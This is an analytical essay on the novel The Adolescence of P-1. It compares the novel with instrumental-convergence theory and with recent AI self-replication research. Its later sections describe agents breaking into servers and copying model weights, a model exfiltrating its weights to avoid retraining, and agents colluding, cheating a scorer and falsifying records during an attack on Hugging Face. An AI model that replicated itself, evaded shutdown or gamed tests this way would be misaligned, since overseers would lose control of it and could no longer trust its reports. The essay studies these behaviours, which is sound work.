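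*Hide and Seek* could have borrowed from *WarGames*, because nine months was enough time to write and shoot an hour of television on the CBC's usual schedule. The changes to Ryan's plot are mixed evidence that it did. The high school and the home computer are in *WarGames* but not in the novel. However, the CBC dropped the war-simulating computer, the part of the novel most like the American film. A producer who only wanted to copy *WarGames* would have had good reason to keep it.

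B&S About Movies concludes that the success of *WarGames* inspired the CBC to make the film, but that the film is not a copy. This is plausible, though the reviewer's only evidence is the timing. News reports may also have inspired the film. In the summer of 1983, the American press reported that a group of Milwaukee teenagers called the 414s had used home computers to get into machines at Los Alamos National Laboratory and elsewhere. Sam Levene, who ran *For the Record* until 1982, told Eichhorn that its producers often got their ideas from newspapers.

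The closer model for a computer that wants to rule people is *Colossus: The Forbin Project* (1970), based on a 1966 novel by D. F. Jones, in which an American defence computer uses nuclear missiles to make humanity obey it. The idea doesn't come from *WarGames*, where the machine is only trying to finish its game.

### Reviewers and programmers

The Kirkus Reviews reviewer, writing four weeks before the novel came out, enjoyed it a great deal. The reviewer found the technical passages almost impossible to follow at times but didn't mind, because P-1 was "outrageously fetching" as a character. The reviewer also called Gregory "likably amoral" and praised Ryan as a born storyteller, but made fun of his prose, in which beads of sweat "make their appearance" on people's foreheads.

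People who worked with computers could follow the technical passages, so they had more to argue about. In 1981 Byrd objected that Ryan gave no believable account of how P-1 learned to understand language, and Sheldon remembered not believing that P-1 could have taken over Univac's operating system. Others have recommended the book to their colleagues for decades.

The warmest recommendation came in November 2018, when a reviewer nominated the novel for the Cybersecurity Canon, a list of books that people in computer security ought to read. Palo Alto Networks, which published the review, modelled the list on baseball's Hall of Fame and invited anyone in the field to nominate a book, so the nomination is one enthusiast's opinion rather than the profession's. The reviewer calls the book a fun and easy read and is shocked by how many of today's techniques Ryan foresaw.

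Some of the review's examples are good. "Advanced persistent threat" is the security industry's name for an intruder who stays inside an organisation's computers for months or years and covers his tracks, as P-1 does. The review also credits Ryan with "command and control", the system through which an attacker directs captured computers and receives their responses, and Gregory's status command fits this well.

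Other examples give Ryan too much credit. The review lists the Internet as a prediction because P-1 depends on connected mainframes, but the ARPANET had been connecting computers since 1969. It lists Bitcoin mining because P-1 can get money from the banks' computers, but mining means doing calculations to earn new bitcoins, which P-1 doesn't do. A better comparison would have been criminals who secretly run mining programs on other people's computers, because they also use stolen computing power and do best when the owner doesn't notice. The reviewer also puts Ryan more than 45 years ahead of his time, though the review appeared only 41 years after the book.

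The book still turned up in recommendations in December 2025, when a user of Hacker News, a discussion site popular with programmers, asked for fiction that programmers would like. One reply in *Ask HN*, from the user code_Whisperer, listed *The Adolescence of P-1*, marked "vintage", along with six other novels. The reply gave no reasons and credited Neal Stephenson's *Snow Crash* to William Gibson, so it shows little more than that one user remembered the book fondly.

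A programmer called trønderen was less keen, replying to thatraja in *Programming Fiction?*, a discussion on the programmers' site Code Project, that the novel was fun but was never meant to be reliable from an IT professional's point of view. In trønderen's opinion, it had also dated far more than James Hogan's books, including *The Two Faces of Tomorrow*, and wasn't worth great effort to find. About four decades earlier, Byrd had also compared Ryan with that Hogan novel and preferred Hogan.

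Ryan made some effort to get the technology right. He described the System/360's status word correctly and took his learning method from a real article. He also included so much technical detail that the Kirkus reviewer got lost, which suggests he cared about accuracy. He is careful about the computers that Gregory works on himself, but much less careful once P-1 has to run on everyone else's or learn to think. Readers interested in the break-ins are therefore likely to trust him more than readers interested in the artificial intelligence.

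The Palo Alto Networks reviewer and trønderen both say the novel is out of print. The Code Project user who had asked for suggestions looked it up, complained that even used copies were expensive, and wished for a digital edition. Many people who recommend the book today may be remembering a paperback they read decades ago.

### Did it influence real worms?

Admirers often conflate three claims about the book: that Ryan anticipated computer worms, that his novel spread the idea of them, and that it inspired someone to write one.

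Ryan anticipated some of what worms later did. The Internet worm, the closest real match to P-1, came eleven years after the book. But Ryan didn't invent the self-copying program, because Creeper, ANIMAL and the fictional programs of David Gerrold and John Brunner all came first. The Palo Alto Networks reviewer says Ryan based his story on Creeper's but offers no evidence that he had heard of Creeper. Even if he had, Creeper didn't break into computers, learn or hide, so he would have had to add most of what makes P-1 interesting.

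The source usually cited for the second claim is Rob Rosenberger, a consultant who ran a website about computer virus myths. In Scientific American's *When did the term 'computer virus' arise?* (1997), he wrote that Ryan's novel and Brunner's *The Shockwave Rider* "helped to promote the concept of a replicating program". He was one of four experts who answered the question, and the other three mentioned neither book. Steven White of IBM traced the term to Fred Cohen, a doctoral student in California in the early 1980s, and to Cohen's adviser, who noticed the resemblance to biology. Alex Haddox of the antivirus company Symantec pointed to earlier work by the mathematician John von Neumann, who worked out in the 1940s that a program could copy itself.

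The fourth expert, Jacob Motola, gave some of the credit to *Scientific American* itself. He said its Computer Recreations column had described the idea behind the first malicious programs. In May 1984 the magazine had published an article on Core War, a game in which two programs compete for control of a computer's memory.

Rosenberger gives no sales figures and names no readers, but there is better evidence that the book reached people who worked with computers. By 1982 Shoch and Hupp, two of the few people who had written a worm, were recommending it to other researchers. *Byte* had discussed the novel at length in 1981, in an issue devoted to artificial intelligence. The book therefore helped spread the idea of a self-spreading program among such readers, though nothing suggests that it mattered more than Brunner's.

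The third claim has the least evidence. Rosenberger doesn't make it, and the dates rule out Creeper and ANIMAL. The Xerox worms are the best candidates, since Shoch and Hupp clearly knew the book. But recommending it in a paper five years after it was published doesn't show that they had read it before they started, or that it influenced them. They were trying to use idle computers, an idea that would have occurred to them anyway in a research centre full of Altos.

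The novel's influence is clearer in the case of the L3 Technologies specialist who credits it for a career in machine learning, but that case doesn't involve worms. Robert Morris, the student who released the Internet worm, was twelve when the novel came out and could have read it as a teenager. Thousands of other programmers who never wrote a worm could have read it too, so this is weak evidence that it influenced him.

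## Comparison with the theory of instrumental drives

In March 2008, three decades after Ryan's novel came out, the computer scientist Steve Omohundro gave a talk at the University of Memphis about a chess-playing robot, transcribed in *AGI-08 Talk* (Omohundro, 2009). He said that unless its designers were very careful, the robot would resist being turned off, break into other machines, copy itself and steal resources. He compared it to a sociopath obsessed with chess. Most of the behaviour he describes also appears in *The Adolescence of P-1*.

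The resemblance is partly misleading. Gregory wrote P-1 to seek storage and hide, whereas Omohundro's robot does such things without being told to, because they help it win at chess.

### Final and instrumental goals

Here, an agent is anything that pursues goals, including a program. It wants a final goal for its own sake and an instrumental goal because it helps to achieve another goal. A miser and a couple saving for a house may put away the same amount every month, but money is a final goal for the miser and an instrumental one for the couple. An observer might not be able to tell them apart until something changes, such as a relative giving the couple a house. The couple can then stop saving, but the miser will carry on.

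In *The Superintelligent Will*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2012) builds two claims on this distinction. The first, the orthogonality thesis, is that almost any level of intelligence could go with almost any final goal, so a brilliant machine's only final goal might be to count the grains of sand on a beach. The second, the instrumental convergence thesis, is that agents with very different final goals will tend to pursue some of the same instrumental goals, because a few things are useful for nearly any final goal. If he is right, people could predict part of what a machine will do without knowing its final goal.

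Omohundro had already made a similar argument in *The Basic AI Drives* (Omohundro, 2007), which appeared in a conference volume in February 2008. He called the shared goals "drives", meaning "tendencies which will be present unless explicitly counteracted". Bostrom thought the word was catchy but unhelpful, because it suggests an urge that a person feels and sometimes resists. Most people file a tax return to avoid trouble, for example, but we wouldn't normally say they have a drive to do it. P-1 describes its own aims as something like hunger and fear, which are the kind of urges Bostrom didn't want the term to suggest.

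### The argument for each drive

The argument for self-preservation is the simplest. A chess robot can't win games while it is switched off, so a robot with the goal of winning has a reason to stay on. Omohundro (2016) says in *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence* that his nine-year-old nephew can explain this to his friends, though adults in some of his audiences stood up, red in the face, to dispute it.

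Bostrom is more careful about when the argument applies. The agent's goal has to extend into the future, and the agent has to be able to help achieve that goal if it survives. He also points out that a program can make exact copies of itself, so it may have little reason to protect any particular copy as long as something with the same goals carries on.

In Bostrom's view, keeping one's goals unchanged is even more basic than survival. An agent whose goals change will work toward the new ones, so its present goals give it a reason to prevent the change. Omohundro's example is an agent that loves books until an arsonist gives it the goal of burning them.

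Both writers allow exceptions. An agent might drop part of a goal if that part takes up too much memory and will probably never matter. It might have a final goal about its own character, such as becoming more compassionate. It might also adopt a new goal to influence others. Omohundro credits the researcher Carl Shulman with the example of an agent that makes itself want revenge on anyone who harms it, even when taking revenge would leave it worse off, and then tells everyone. If others believe the threat, they will leave the agent alone.

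A program has reason to improve itself because it benefits from a better method for as long as it runs. But a careless change to its code might also alter its goals, so Omohundro expects it to study itself closely and state its goals clearly before it rewrites anything. He doubts that designers could stop these rewrites by putting operating-system barriers around the code, since an intelligent program would treat the barriers as a problem to solve. It might build a second program to do whatever it was forbidden to do itself.

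Almost any goal is also easier to achieve with more matter, energy, space and time. Even a modest goal may not limit how much of these a machine would use. Bostrom imagines a machine that only has to make 32 paperclips. Afterwards, it could use more resources to check the count again and again. Each check is worth less than the one before, but the machine will keep going if it has nothing more useful to do and checking has no drawbacks.

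Gathering resources usually takes some effort. Bostrom says that an agent without easy ways of getting or using resources may not find them worth the effort, and that rivals may already have taken them. He also lists better technology as a separate instrumental goal, with the same warning about effort.

### A small mathematical version

These arguments are informal, and "most goals" needs a definition when there are infinitely many possible goals. *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019) gives a precise one for simplified worlds, which have a limited number of situations, called states, and actions that lead from one state to another. A reward function gives each state a number that represents how much the agent wants to be there. An optimal agent takes the actions that earn it the most reward over time.

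Suppose an agent can either let somebody switch it off, which leads to one outcome, or stay on and choose among three others. Nobody knows what it wants, so we can draw a value for each of the four outcomes independently from the same distribution, with no ties. Each outcome is then equally likely to be the best, so staying on is best in three cases out of four. If staying on left 99 outcomes to choose from, it would be best in 99 cases out of 100.

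The outcome the agent wants most is more likely to be among the three outcomes than to be the single outcome of being off, even if the agent doesn't value its own survival.

Turner and colleagues also define power, as the ability to achieve a wide range of goals. Their formula for the power of a state s is:

POWER(s) = ((1 − γ) / γ) × average of [V(s) − R(s)]

V(s) is the most reward an agent could collect starting from s. The formula subtracts R(s), the reward for s itself, because the agent had no control over where it started. The discount rate γ, between 0 and 1, sets how much future rewards count, and the fraction in front keeps the total from growing without limit as γ approaches 1. The average is over all the reward functions the agent might have.

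If each outcome's value is drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, being permanently off has a power of 1/2, the average of a single draw. The state in which the agent can choose among three permanent outcomes has a power of 3/4, the average of the highest of three draws.

The theorems don't depend on random draws. Any four different values, say 10, 5, 2 and 0, can be assigned to the four outcomes in 24 different orders. Being off gets the 10 in six of these, and one of the other outcomes gets it in the remaining 18. When Turner and colleagues say that something holds for "most" reward functions, they mean roughly that for any reward function that favours being off, rearranging its values produces at least as many that don't.

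"Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power" uses the video game Pac-Man as an example, without its usual scoring. If going left would get the player killed by a ghost, going right is best for most reward functions, including many that have nothing to do with eating dots, because a living player can still reach thousands of different outcomes. The paper concludes that a far-sighted agent would generally stop people from deactivating it, if it could.

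The proof covers agents that choose perfectly in worlds they can fully observe. P-1 meets neither condition, since it learns from its mistakes and knows nothing about a computer until it gets in. Turner later extended the results to many kinds of agents that don't choose perfectly. But the 2019 paper only conjectures that agents would gather resources at everyone else's expense, and it notes that designers try to choose good rewards rather than picking them at random.

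### Objections and replies

The most common objection to the theory is that something can be useful without being worth pursuing. In *Instrumental Divergence*, Gallow says that a billion dollars would help him achieve his goals, but he is not at all likely to try to become a billionaire, because he doesn't value the money more than the time it would take. A machine whose only goal is to bring somebody milk from the shop as soon as possible would set back that goal by stopping to gather resources on the way.

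In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, Thorstad (2026) thinks that people who fear an AI takeover must show something even stronger, that many agents would pursue power so far that their success would permanently disempower humanity. He would like more money, for example, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the law. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne make a similar point about countries, which can seek power without destroying all their competitors, partly because they may care at least a little about the people in those competing countries.

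Gallow also tested the theory directly by asking what a superintelligent agent with random desires would probably choose. In a single choice between two actions, the agent is equally likely to prefer either one. The four-outcome example is consistent with this result because the agent there picks among three outcomes after staying on. If chance picked instead, staying on would be worth the average of the three outcomes rather than the best, and the agent would prefer to be off half the time.

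He did find three biases. The agent is somewhat more likely to choose actions that leave less to chance, to keep its own desires, and to choose whatever gives it more choices later. To see why it tends to keep its desires, suppose it will later choose between A and B, and changing its desires now would make it choose A. If it keeps its desires, it can get either A or B, whichever it prefers. Keeping them therefore allows two outcomes and changing them allows one, so if the values it assigns to the three outcomes are independent and random, it will keep its desires two times in three.

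None of these biases is towards survival or resources. Gallow shows this with a game of Russian roulette. The agent can either take a safe option that ends the game or play and face a one-in-six chance of dying. If it survives, it gets the same choice again. An agent with random desires is more likely to play, because playing can lead to many more choices. So a preference for keeping options open may make an agent risk its life.

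Thorstad's sharpest objection is to counting outcomes at all. He replaces the single state of being switched off with Dreamland, which an agent can never leave but where it can move freely among many harmless states, such as counting sheep. If Dreamland has enough states, the theorem implies that most reward functions favour going there. In the four-outcome example, splitting "off" into ten outcomes cuts the chance that staying on is best from three in four to three in thirteen, or about 23 percent.

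An obvious reply is that a sensible agent would see that the ten outcomes are nearly the same and value them alike. Thorstad has some sympathy with this, but points out that it gives up the counting that made shutdown look unlikely. Counting only the differences an agent would care about can repair the example, but that requires knowing what the agent cares about, and the theorem was attractive because it seemed to make this unnecessary.

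He also doubts that we can learn much about trained systems from random goals. He values helping an old lady across the street far above robbing her, and he could not easily have had those two values the other way round. When he asked OpenAI's language model GPT-4o to imagine that its only aim was to cure cancer as quickly as possible, it refused to give everybody tumours to speed up the research. The GPT-4o example is weaker evidence than his other arguments, because a system can describe the right thing to do without being disposed to do it.

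Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, replies to Gallow and to an earlier paper, *What power-seeking theorems do not show* (Thorstad, 2024). He defends part of the theory with a more general model, a branching tree of choices and chance events that ends in outcomes the agent may value in any way. In this model, power is useful for most goals. But this fact often fails to predict behaviour, because nobody can say which of two options gives more power without knowing what the agent wants. For example, P-1's plans determine whether one fortified building with very fast memory would give it more power than 20,000 ordinary computers spread across the country.

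Tarsney thinks the theory predicts more when an agent has a good chance of gaining absolute or nearly absolute power. An agent that could bring about any outcome it liked would rarely serve its goal better by giving up that power, whatever the goal. P-1 comes close to having such power over the large computers of the United States, but outside them it can't do even simple physical tasks, such as plugging in a cable.

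### Storage, money and people

P-1's early pursuit of storage is poor evidence for an instrumental drive to acquire resources, because Gregory made storage the program's main goal. P-1 collects storage for its own sake, which can be explained without a theory of instrumental goals.

Gregory also programmed in the link between storage and spreading. Capturing more computers is a means of getting more storage, but Gregory worked this out himself, and P-1 only had to follow his instructions.

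P-1 funds years of uncertain research into Crysto, the low-temperature memory, because it wants a memory that is fast and can hold all of P-1 in one place. Gregory never gave it either of those goals. A need for more capacity would not explain the research. Crysto's four gigabytes would add about 70 percent to the 5,805 megabytes P-1 already has, but by the mid-1970s IBM sold a disk pack that held 200 megabytes, and 21 of them would have held as much as Crysto. P-1 could have had Gregory buy those disks without inventing anything.

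The money and the recruiting fit the theory even better. P-1 needs money only to pay people, and it needs Gregory's company only to get Crysto built. Bostrom observes that an agent with access to expert advice may not need the expertise itself, and P-1 hires Wilfred Hundley although it could presumably have read every paper on cryogenic memory. It gets the grant through its control of the banks, which is more or less what Thorstad says he wouldn't do, and nothing in its original program corresponds to his respect for the law.

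Concealment changes in the same way. Gregory programmed it directly as the secondary goal, so P-1's early hiding is little evidence of an instrumental drive. When P-1 later stops a mainframe and types CALL GREGORY, it gives up some secrecy to get something it wants more. It gives up most of the rest when it negotiates with the military at Pi Delta.

### Survival

P-1's wish to survive fits the theory better than the rest of its early behaviour. Gregory never asked for it, and his rule about deletion worked against it. A program that collects storage has the same reason to avoid deletion as a chess robot has to avoid being switched off.

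It is less clear how such a simple program could have worked this out. Responsible Intelligent Systems' *The fantasies around basic AI drives* (2018) argues that an algorithm's goals have no meaning outside the set of possibilities its designers gave it to search. A chess program searches positions on a board. With more computing power it would search more of them, but it would never try to stop someone from unplugging it, because its search includes only chess positions.

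This is a good objection to a chess program that turns violent, but a weaker one to P-1. P-1 searches among ways of controlling computers, including the one it is running on, and the code it rewrites includes its own deletion routine. It could therefore stumble on the advantage of not deleting itself without any idea of death. But murdering John Burke required an understanding of investigators, aeroplanes and what a flight controller would do with a false display, so P-1 could not have arrived at that by chance. Bostrom would expect the murder, since he thinks many agents would have reason to eliminate potential threats.

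P-1's treatment of its copies also fits Bostrom's account, since it readily gives up single copies to protect the rest. Later it tells Gregory that it doesn't want to die, which sounds more like a person, who usually values survival for its own sake. If P-1 does too, then storage, its original goal and its first reason to survive, has become a means of survival.

### Rewriting itself

That change is a problem for the theory, which predicts that an agent will guard its final goals. P-1 constantly rewrites its own code to make it more efficient, which fits the drive for self-improvement. But Omohundro expects a program to understand itself in detail before it does this, and P-1 begins to study its own past only after a good deal of rewriting.

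If P-1 rewrites itself without safeguards, its goals could change even if mistakes are rare. Suppose it revises itself once a day, and each revision has a one-in-a-thousand chance of altering a goal. After three years, there is only about a one-in-three chance that its goals are unchanged. Its thousands of copies could also change in different ways. A program that cared about its goals would check each new version against a protected statement of them, but no reviewer of the novel mentions such a check.

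Southan, Ward and Semler (2025) argue in *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* that an agent can drop a goal without failing to be rational about means. Once the agent drops the goal, it no longer has it, so it isn't failing to pursue any goal it has. Bostrom's argument is about the moment before the change, when the agent still has the goal and can foresee that dropping it will make success less likely. His argument seems stronger for an agent that looks ahead, but P-1 may not have been looking ahead when it made most of its revisions.

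If Gregory's deletion rule was one of P-1's goals, the theory's predictions about survival and about goals conflict, because a program that protected its goals would have kept the rule and accepted deletion when the rule called for it. The predictions are compatible only if the rule was instead an obstacle between P-1 and its real goal, like the barrier around a supervisor.

P-1 avoids one trap that Omohundro describes. If a chess robot's goal is to make the number in its win counter as large as possible, it can stop playing and change the number. P-1 keeps a count of its storage and routinely falsifies reports, so it could have changed the count to a billion megabytes. It keeps capturing real computers instead, so its goal must concern the storage itself rather than the count.

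### The end at Pi Delta

For most of its time at Pi Delta, P-1 behaves much as Bostrom would predict. He warns that an agent may cooperate with people while cooperation serves its goals and turn on them when it doesn't. P-1 guards the site but prepares for the arrangement to fail.

When the soldiers attack, P-1 lets them in to avoid more deaths. This is hard to explain if it cares only about surviving and gathering resources, because it is giving up its best computers and Crysto to people who have come to destroy it. A surviving copy elsewhere would reduce the loss, but would not give P-1 a reason to care how many soldiers die.

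P-1's decision to set off the remaining explosives after the soldiers kill Gregory doesn't fit the theory much better. A threat of revenge can be useful, as in Shulman's example, but only if the other side knows about it in time. Once Gregory is dead, revenge cannot protect him. Concealment may be part of the reason, but Ryan presents the explosion mainly as an act of grief.

None of this refutes the orthogonality thesis, since a machine could have mercy or friendship among its final goals. But P-1 didn't start with these goals and didn't resist acquiring them, which is harder to reconcile with the theory of instrumental drives. Thorstad's account may suit this part of the novel better. He expects systems that learn from a lot of human writing to pick up a good understanding of morality, and P-1 is well read. But it had done this reading before it killed Burke, so whatever it learned took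 effect only afterward.

### Three reasons to spread

A program may copy itself from computer to computer because it was programmed to, because copies that spread come to outnumber those that don't, or because it has calculated that spreading would help it achieve its goals. Only the last case involves an instrumental goal of the kind Omohundro and Bostrom describe. The real programs of the period, such as Creeper and ANIMAL, spread because their programmers had written instructions to do so.

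When a program has many copies, natural selection can act on them if they differ, pass on their differences and spread at different rates. The program doesn't have to want anything. Suppose half of P-1's copies double every 147 days, its average rate after the first 114 computers, and a revision lets the other half double every 100 days. After three years, the faster kind will outnumber the slower by about eleven to one. Bostrom points out that evolved creatures tend to want food and safety, whereas an artificial mind need not care about either. A program that has multiplied and changed for years might resemble evolved creatures more than the machines he had in mind.

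Selection could even explain the events of September 1974. If one copy in twenty had revised itself so that it ignored jobs arriving from outside, Gregory's killer program would have left about six of the 114 copies. Those six and all their descendants would also have ignored his status command. P-1 would have become indestructible and silent without deciding anything. The deletion rule could have vanished in the same way, because copies that obeyed it would have removed themselves, leaving only those that had lost it.

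Ryan tells the story differently. P-1 is already alive by then, and it is one individual in many places, so its copies never compete.

| Stage of the novel | Told to | Selection | Worked it out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Release in Chicago, September 1974 | Yes, Gregory wrote the instruction | Hardly any time for it | No |
| Survival of the killer program | No, Gregory wanted it dead | Possible, but not Ryan's explanation | Yes, according to the narrator |
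| Growth to about 20,000 computers | Yes | Possible, but not Ryan's explanation | Partly, as it learns to use the telephone switches |
| Crysto and the move to Pi Delta | No | No | Yes, but it is now gathering itself together |
| Attempted escape by microwave | No | No | Yes |

P-1 does most of its spreading because Gregory told it to, before it does most of its reasoning. When it begins to plan for its own safety, it decides that 20,000 scattered computers are not enough and tries to move into a single building. This is the best sign that it has stopped gathering computers for their own sake, because a program that only followed Gregory's instructions would have kept looking for the next telephone line.

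The copy that answers Linda in Waterloo might be a remnant of the early spread, a descendant of a copy that was good at staying hidden, or a backup that P-1 placed there on purpose. Its only message is a request to keep quiet, which Gregory's original program would also have had reason to make.

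## Comparison with the behaviour of present AI systems

If P-1's first copies took up 100K each, the larger System/360s had room for one. A present AI model is much harder to move because it consists almost entirely of weights, the billions of numbers set during training, and it needs special chips to produce words at a useful speed. To operate as P-1 does, a model would need a copy of its weights, a computer with suitable chips, either money to rent that computer or stolen access to it, and some way to stay unnoticed.

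A language model normally can't read its own weights, according to *Self-Replicating Language Models* (2026), so it can't copy itself the way a program copies a file. But a model can work as an agent, with ordinary software carrying out the commands it writes. If the agent can reach the computer that stores its weights, it can copy them like any other file. Companies such as Anthropic and OpenAI don't release the weights of their best models, so an agent running on one of those would first have to steal them. Anyone, including an agent, can download the weights of an open-weight model.

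A model's weights do nothing without software to run them. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026) defines a self-replicating agent as one that moves its weights, its application code and the software it runs on, and produces a working copy, all without human supervision.

The open-weight model Qwen3.5-122B-A10B, from the Chinese company Alibaba, takes up about 119 gigabytes, twenty times all the storage P-1 has when it contacts Gregory again. Sending it over a 2,400-bit-per-second telephone line would have taken more than twelve years. The model needs two Nvidia H100 chips, which rent for $5 to $8 an hour. Smaller Qwen models run on a single A100, an older chip, for $1 to $2 an hour. Running one copy of a smaller model for a year costs roughly $9,000 to $18,000, and running 20,000 copies would cost $175 million to $350 million. P-1 had the banks' money but hardly needed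 it for computing, because it ran on computers that other people were already paying for.

### The threat model and the first tests

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, set out the "rogue replication threat model" in November 2024. According to *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (Air, Volkov and colleagues, 2026), METR treated agents that acquire resources and evade shutdown as a separate class of threat. P-1 would belong in that class from its first day in Chicago.

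AI companies have since given replication less weight in their safety rules. Anthropic first listed it as a trigger for stronger safeguards, reduced it to a "checkpoint" in 2024 and dropped it from those triggers in 2026. OpenAI moved it to a research category that no longer holds up a release. The timing is odd because models were getting better at replication. The UK government's AI Security Institute reported that models' success rate in its replication tests rose from 5 percent to 60 percent between 2023 and 2025.

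80,000 Hours' *Landmark new METR report* discusses a later METR study, from 2026, of whether AI systems could start "rogue deployments" inside the companies that make them. An agent there would find model weights and chips in the same building, so it could skip the hardest parts of P-1's spread.

The institute's RepliBench (2025) divides replication into obtaining resources, getting the weights out, installing them on another computer and staying there. Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored above 50 percent on 15 of the 20 groups of tasks, but the scoring was generous because a task counted as solved if any of ten attempts worked. A model that succeeds only once in fifteen tries would pass such a task about half the time. RepliBench also tested each skill separately, whereas a real agent has to complete every step in one run to replicate.

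Other researchers had tested copying from start to finish, but gave the agent access to the second computer. Air and colleagues report that an older Qwen model succeeded 70 percent of the time under those conditions.

### Breaking in and copying in one run

Air and colleagues at Palisade Research tested the break-in and the copying together. They told an agent to break into a computer running a deliberately flawed web application and install a working copy of a model there. They named the target but gave the agent no attack code. A run counted as a success only if the new copy answered requests. The table leaves out runs in which the model refused.

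| Model | Runs | Took full control of the target | Copied the weights | Working copy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 (May 2025) | 36 | 36 | 8 | 2 (6%) |
| Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | 37 | 37 | 32 | 6 (16%) |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | 36 | 35 | 35 | 29 (81%) |
| Qwen3.5-122B-A10B | 47 | 30 | 9 | 9 (19%) |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 48 | 28 | 27 | 16 (33%) |

OpenAI's GPT-5.4 also reached 33 percent, while GPT-5 and GPT-5.1 never produced a working copy. These results date from May 2026 and probably understate what newer models can do, since the improvement within the Claude family took only nine months.

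In the novel, breaking in is harder than copying. Gregory spends months on the break-in, but once P-1 controls a supervisor, it copies itself easily. Claude Opus 4 had more trouble with copying. It took control of the target in all 36 runs but failed to set up a copy in 34 of them. Air and colleagues found that later failures usually came from file transfers that timed out, or from agents that reached the limit on how much text they could work with at once.

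This is partly because each target had one fairly simple flaw, had none of the defences a company would normally add, and stored the login details the agent needed. A well-guarded computer would have stopped many more runs at the first step.

The Claude and GPT agents had no access to their own weights, so they installed Qwen's instead. Only the Qwen models copied themselves, as P-1 does, and the largest of them refused the task in 77 of its 124 runs.

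Air and colleagues then tested whether a copy could make another copy. They started Qwen3.6-27B once, on a computer in Canada, and it spread to the United States, Finland and India in 2 hours and 41 minutes without further help. Each copy attacked the next computer, which had a different flaw, and passed on the original instructions. In a separate series of tests with the larger Qwen model, 9 percent of attempts succeeded at the second step and 6 percent at the third.

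If each attempt took an hour and every copy kept trying, the number of copies would double about every twelve hours at a 6 percent success rate and about every two and a half hours at 33 percent. In Ryan's novel, P-1's first 114 computers imply a doubling time of 3.5 to 7 hours, which is within that range. But the researchers supplied every target. Air and colleagues think the main bottleneck outside a laboratory would be finding internet-connected computers that have the right chips and are open to attack. P-1 may have slowed down for a similar reason when it ran out of telephone lines.

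### Copying without an order

The Palisade agents copied a model because they had been instructed to, and P-1 first spread for the same reason. The UK AI Security Institute has reported no spontaneous attempts by models to copy themselves in its tests, even as success rates rose. Other researchers have seen models try to copy themselves under pressure, though the kind of pressure matters a good deal.

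In a 2025 study summarised by Air and colleagues, Zhang and colleagues gave models control of a cluster of computers and put them under operational pressure. More than half of the models tried to replicate. In one scenario in *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice*, an agent must balance a changing load of requests, and in a newer one, an automatic process keeps shutting down parts of the agent's service. Engineers normally handle extra load by starting more copies of a service, so a model that does this may be doing its job. It is worrying when the model ignores a limit on how many copies it may run.

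Greenblatt and colleagues (2024) found a motive closer to the one Bostrom describes, which is to protect the agent's present goals. They trained Claude 3 Opus on documents indicating that its makers would retrain it to comply with harmful requests. The model then copied its weights out in 35 to 80 percent of trials, compared with 0.5 percent in a comparison group. These were controlled tests, and the researchers had deliberately created the threat of retraining.

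### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its models could exploit software flaws, using a set of tasks called ExploitGym. It launched tens of thousands of agents, each meant to work alone. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), about 1,200 of them found a way to leave each other messages, and about 700 went on to attack Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data.

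The agents were trying to pass a test. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that, before the incident, the company's models had never produced a correct answer to 198 of the 898 tasks. Those 198 made up 93 percent of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. Most of the agents had already found the expected answer by cheating, but they believed an automated scorer would also check how they had got it. They hoped data at Hugging Face would help them fool the scorer. OpenAI's version of the test made no such check, so the attack could not have improved their scores.

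METR had an AI model sort the reasons that 100 agents gave for joining the attack. An agent could have several.

| Reason | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| To learn about the scorer or get access to it | 97 |
| To find solutions or records of earlier attempts | 89 |
| To obtain shared infrastructure or login details | 66 |
| To help other agents | 21 |

METR did not check this sorting in detail, and it did the analysis with GPT-5.6 Sol, which also powered about 5 percent of the agents in the attack. The exact counts may be wrong, but OpenAI's investigation also found that cheating on the tasks was a main cause.

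These agents did seek resources as a means to an end. Nobody had told them to collect passwords, whereas Gregory told P-1 to collect storage. OpenAI found that some agents stopped thinking about their own tasks and began gathering access and login details that might help the whole group. Sharing discoveries also let them pool the computing effort of runs that OpenAI had meant to keep separate.

It is less clear that the agents worked all this out from their goals. 80,000 Hours suggests a simpler explanation, that companies train models to be very aggressive about convincing people they have solved a problem. OpenAI used reinforcement learning, which strengthens behaviour that earns a reward, much as Michie's beads did. During a training run that contributed to the main model in the attack, complex cheating became more common and the training reinforced it. An agent trained this way might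 try every available route out of habit, without reasoning from its goals.

Self-preservation played little part in these agents' behaviour. Some ran experiments that were likely to ruin their own chances, or end their runs, because the results might help the others. One agent with a large budget left agreed to such an experiment after others urged it to. It reasoned: "Our own utility maybe already near zero. Sacrifice rational." P-1 also gives up single copies to protect the rest, but its copies share one goal, whereas many of these agents had different tasks.

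Neither METR nor OpenAI describes an agent copying its weights or starting a copy of itself on a captured computer. OpenAI had launched all the agents that ran there, so each agent had others to interact with without copying itself. The closest thing to copying was a handover, in which the agent that started the main message board met a newer agent with the same task and a larger budget, and sent it a file of notes. The notes resembled a small version of P-1's history file. The newer agent went on to direct hundreds of others.

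Heavy traffic from the agents caused an outage on 4 July, and OpenAI rebuilt the server, which erased an earlier message board. By 8 July a new batch of agents had made another, because training had given the model a tendency to make such boards. Ryan didn't think of this way of surviving deletion. P-1 needed at least one copy to survive Gregory's killer program, but the agents could remake the board with nothing left of it on the server.

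The agents also tried to hide what they did, though mostly from the scorer. METR found at least 96 transcripts, of about 1,300, in which an agent had falsified the record of something it did. All were small tests. Agents often thought about how to avoid automatic security checks but only rarely about how to deceive people, and they didn't need to, because people were slow to uncover what was happening. An agent left the first message in May, and an OpenAI team noticed both the messages and the forbidden internet access late that month, but the alert that uncovered the whole affair didn't come until 19 July, almost ten weeks after the first message. The delay resembles the inattention of the administrators in Ryan's novel, which Sheldon found unbelievable.

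### The agent that mined cryptocurrency

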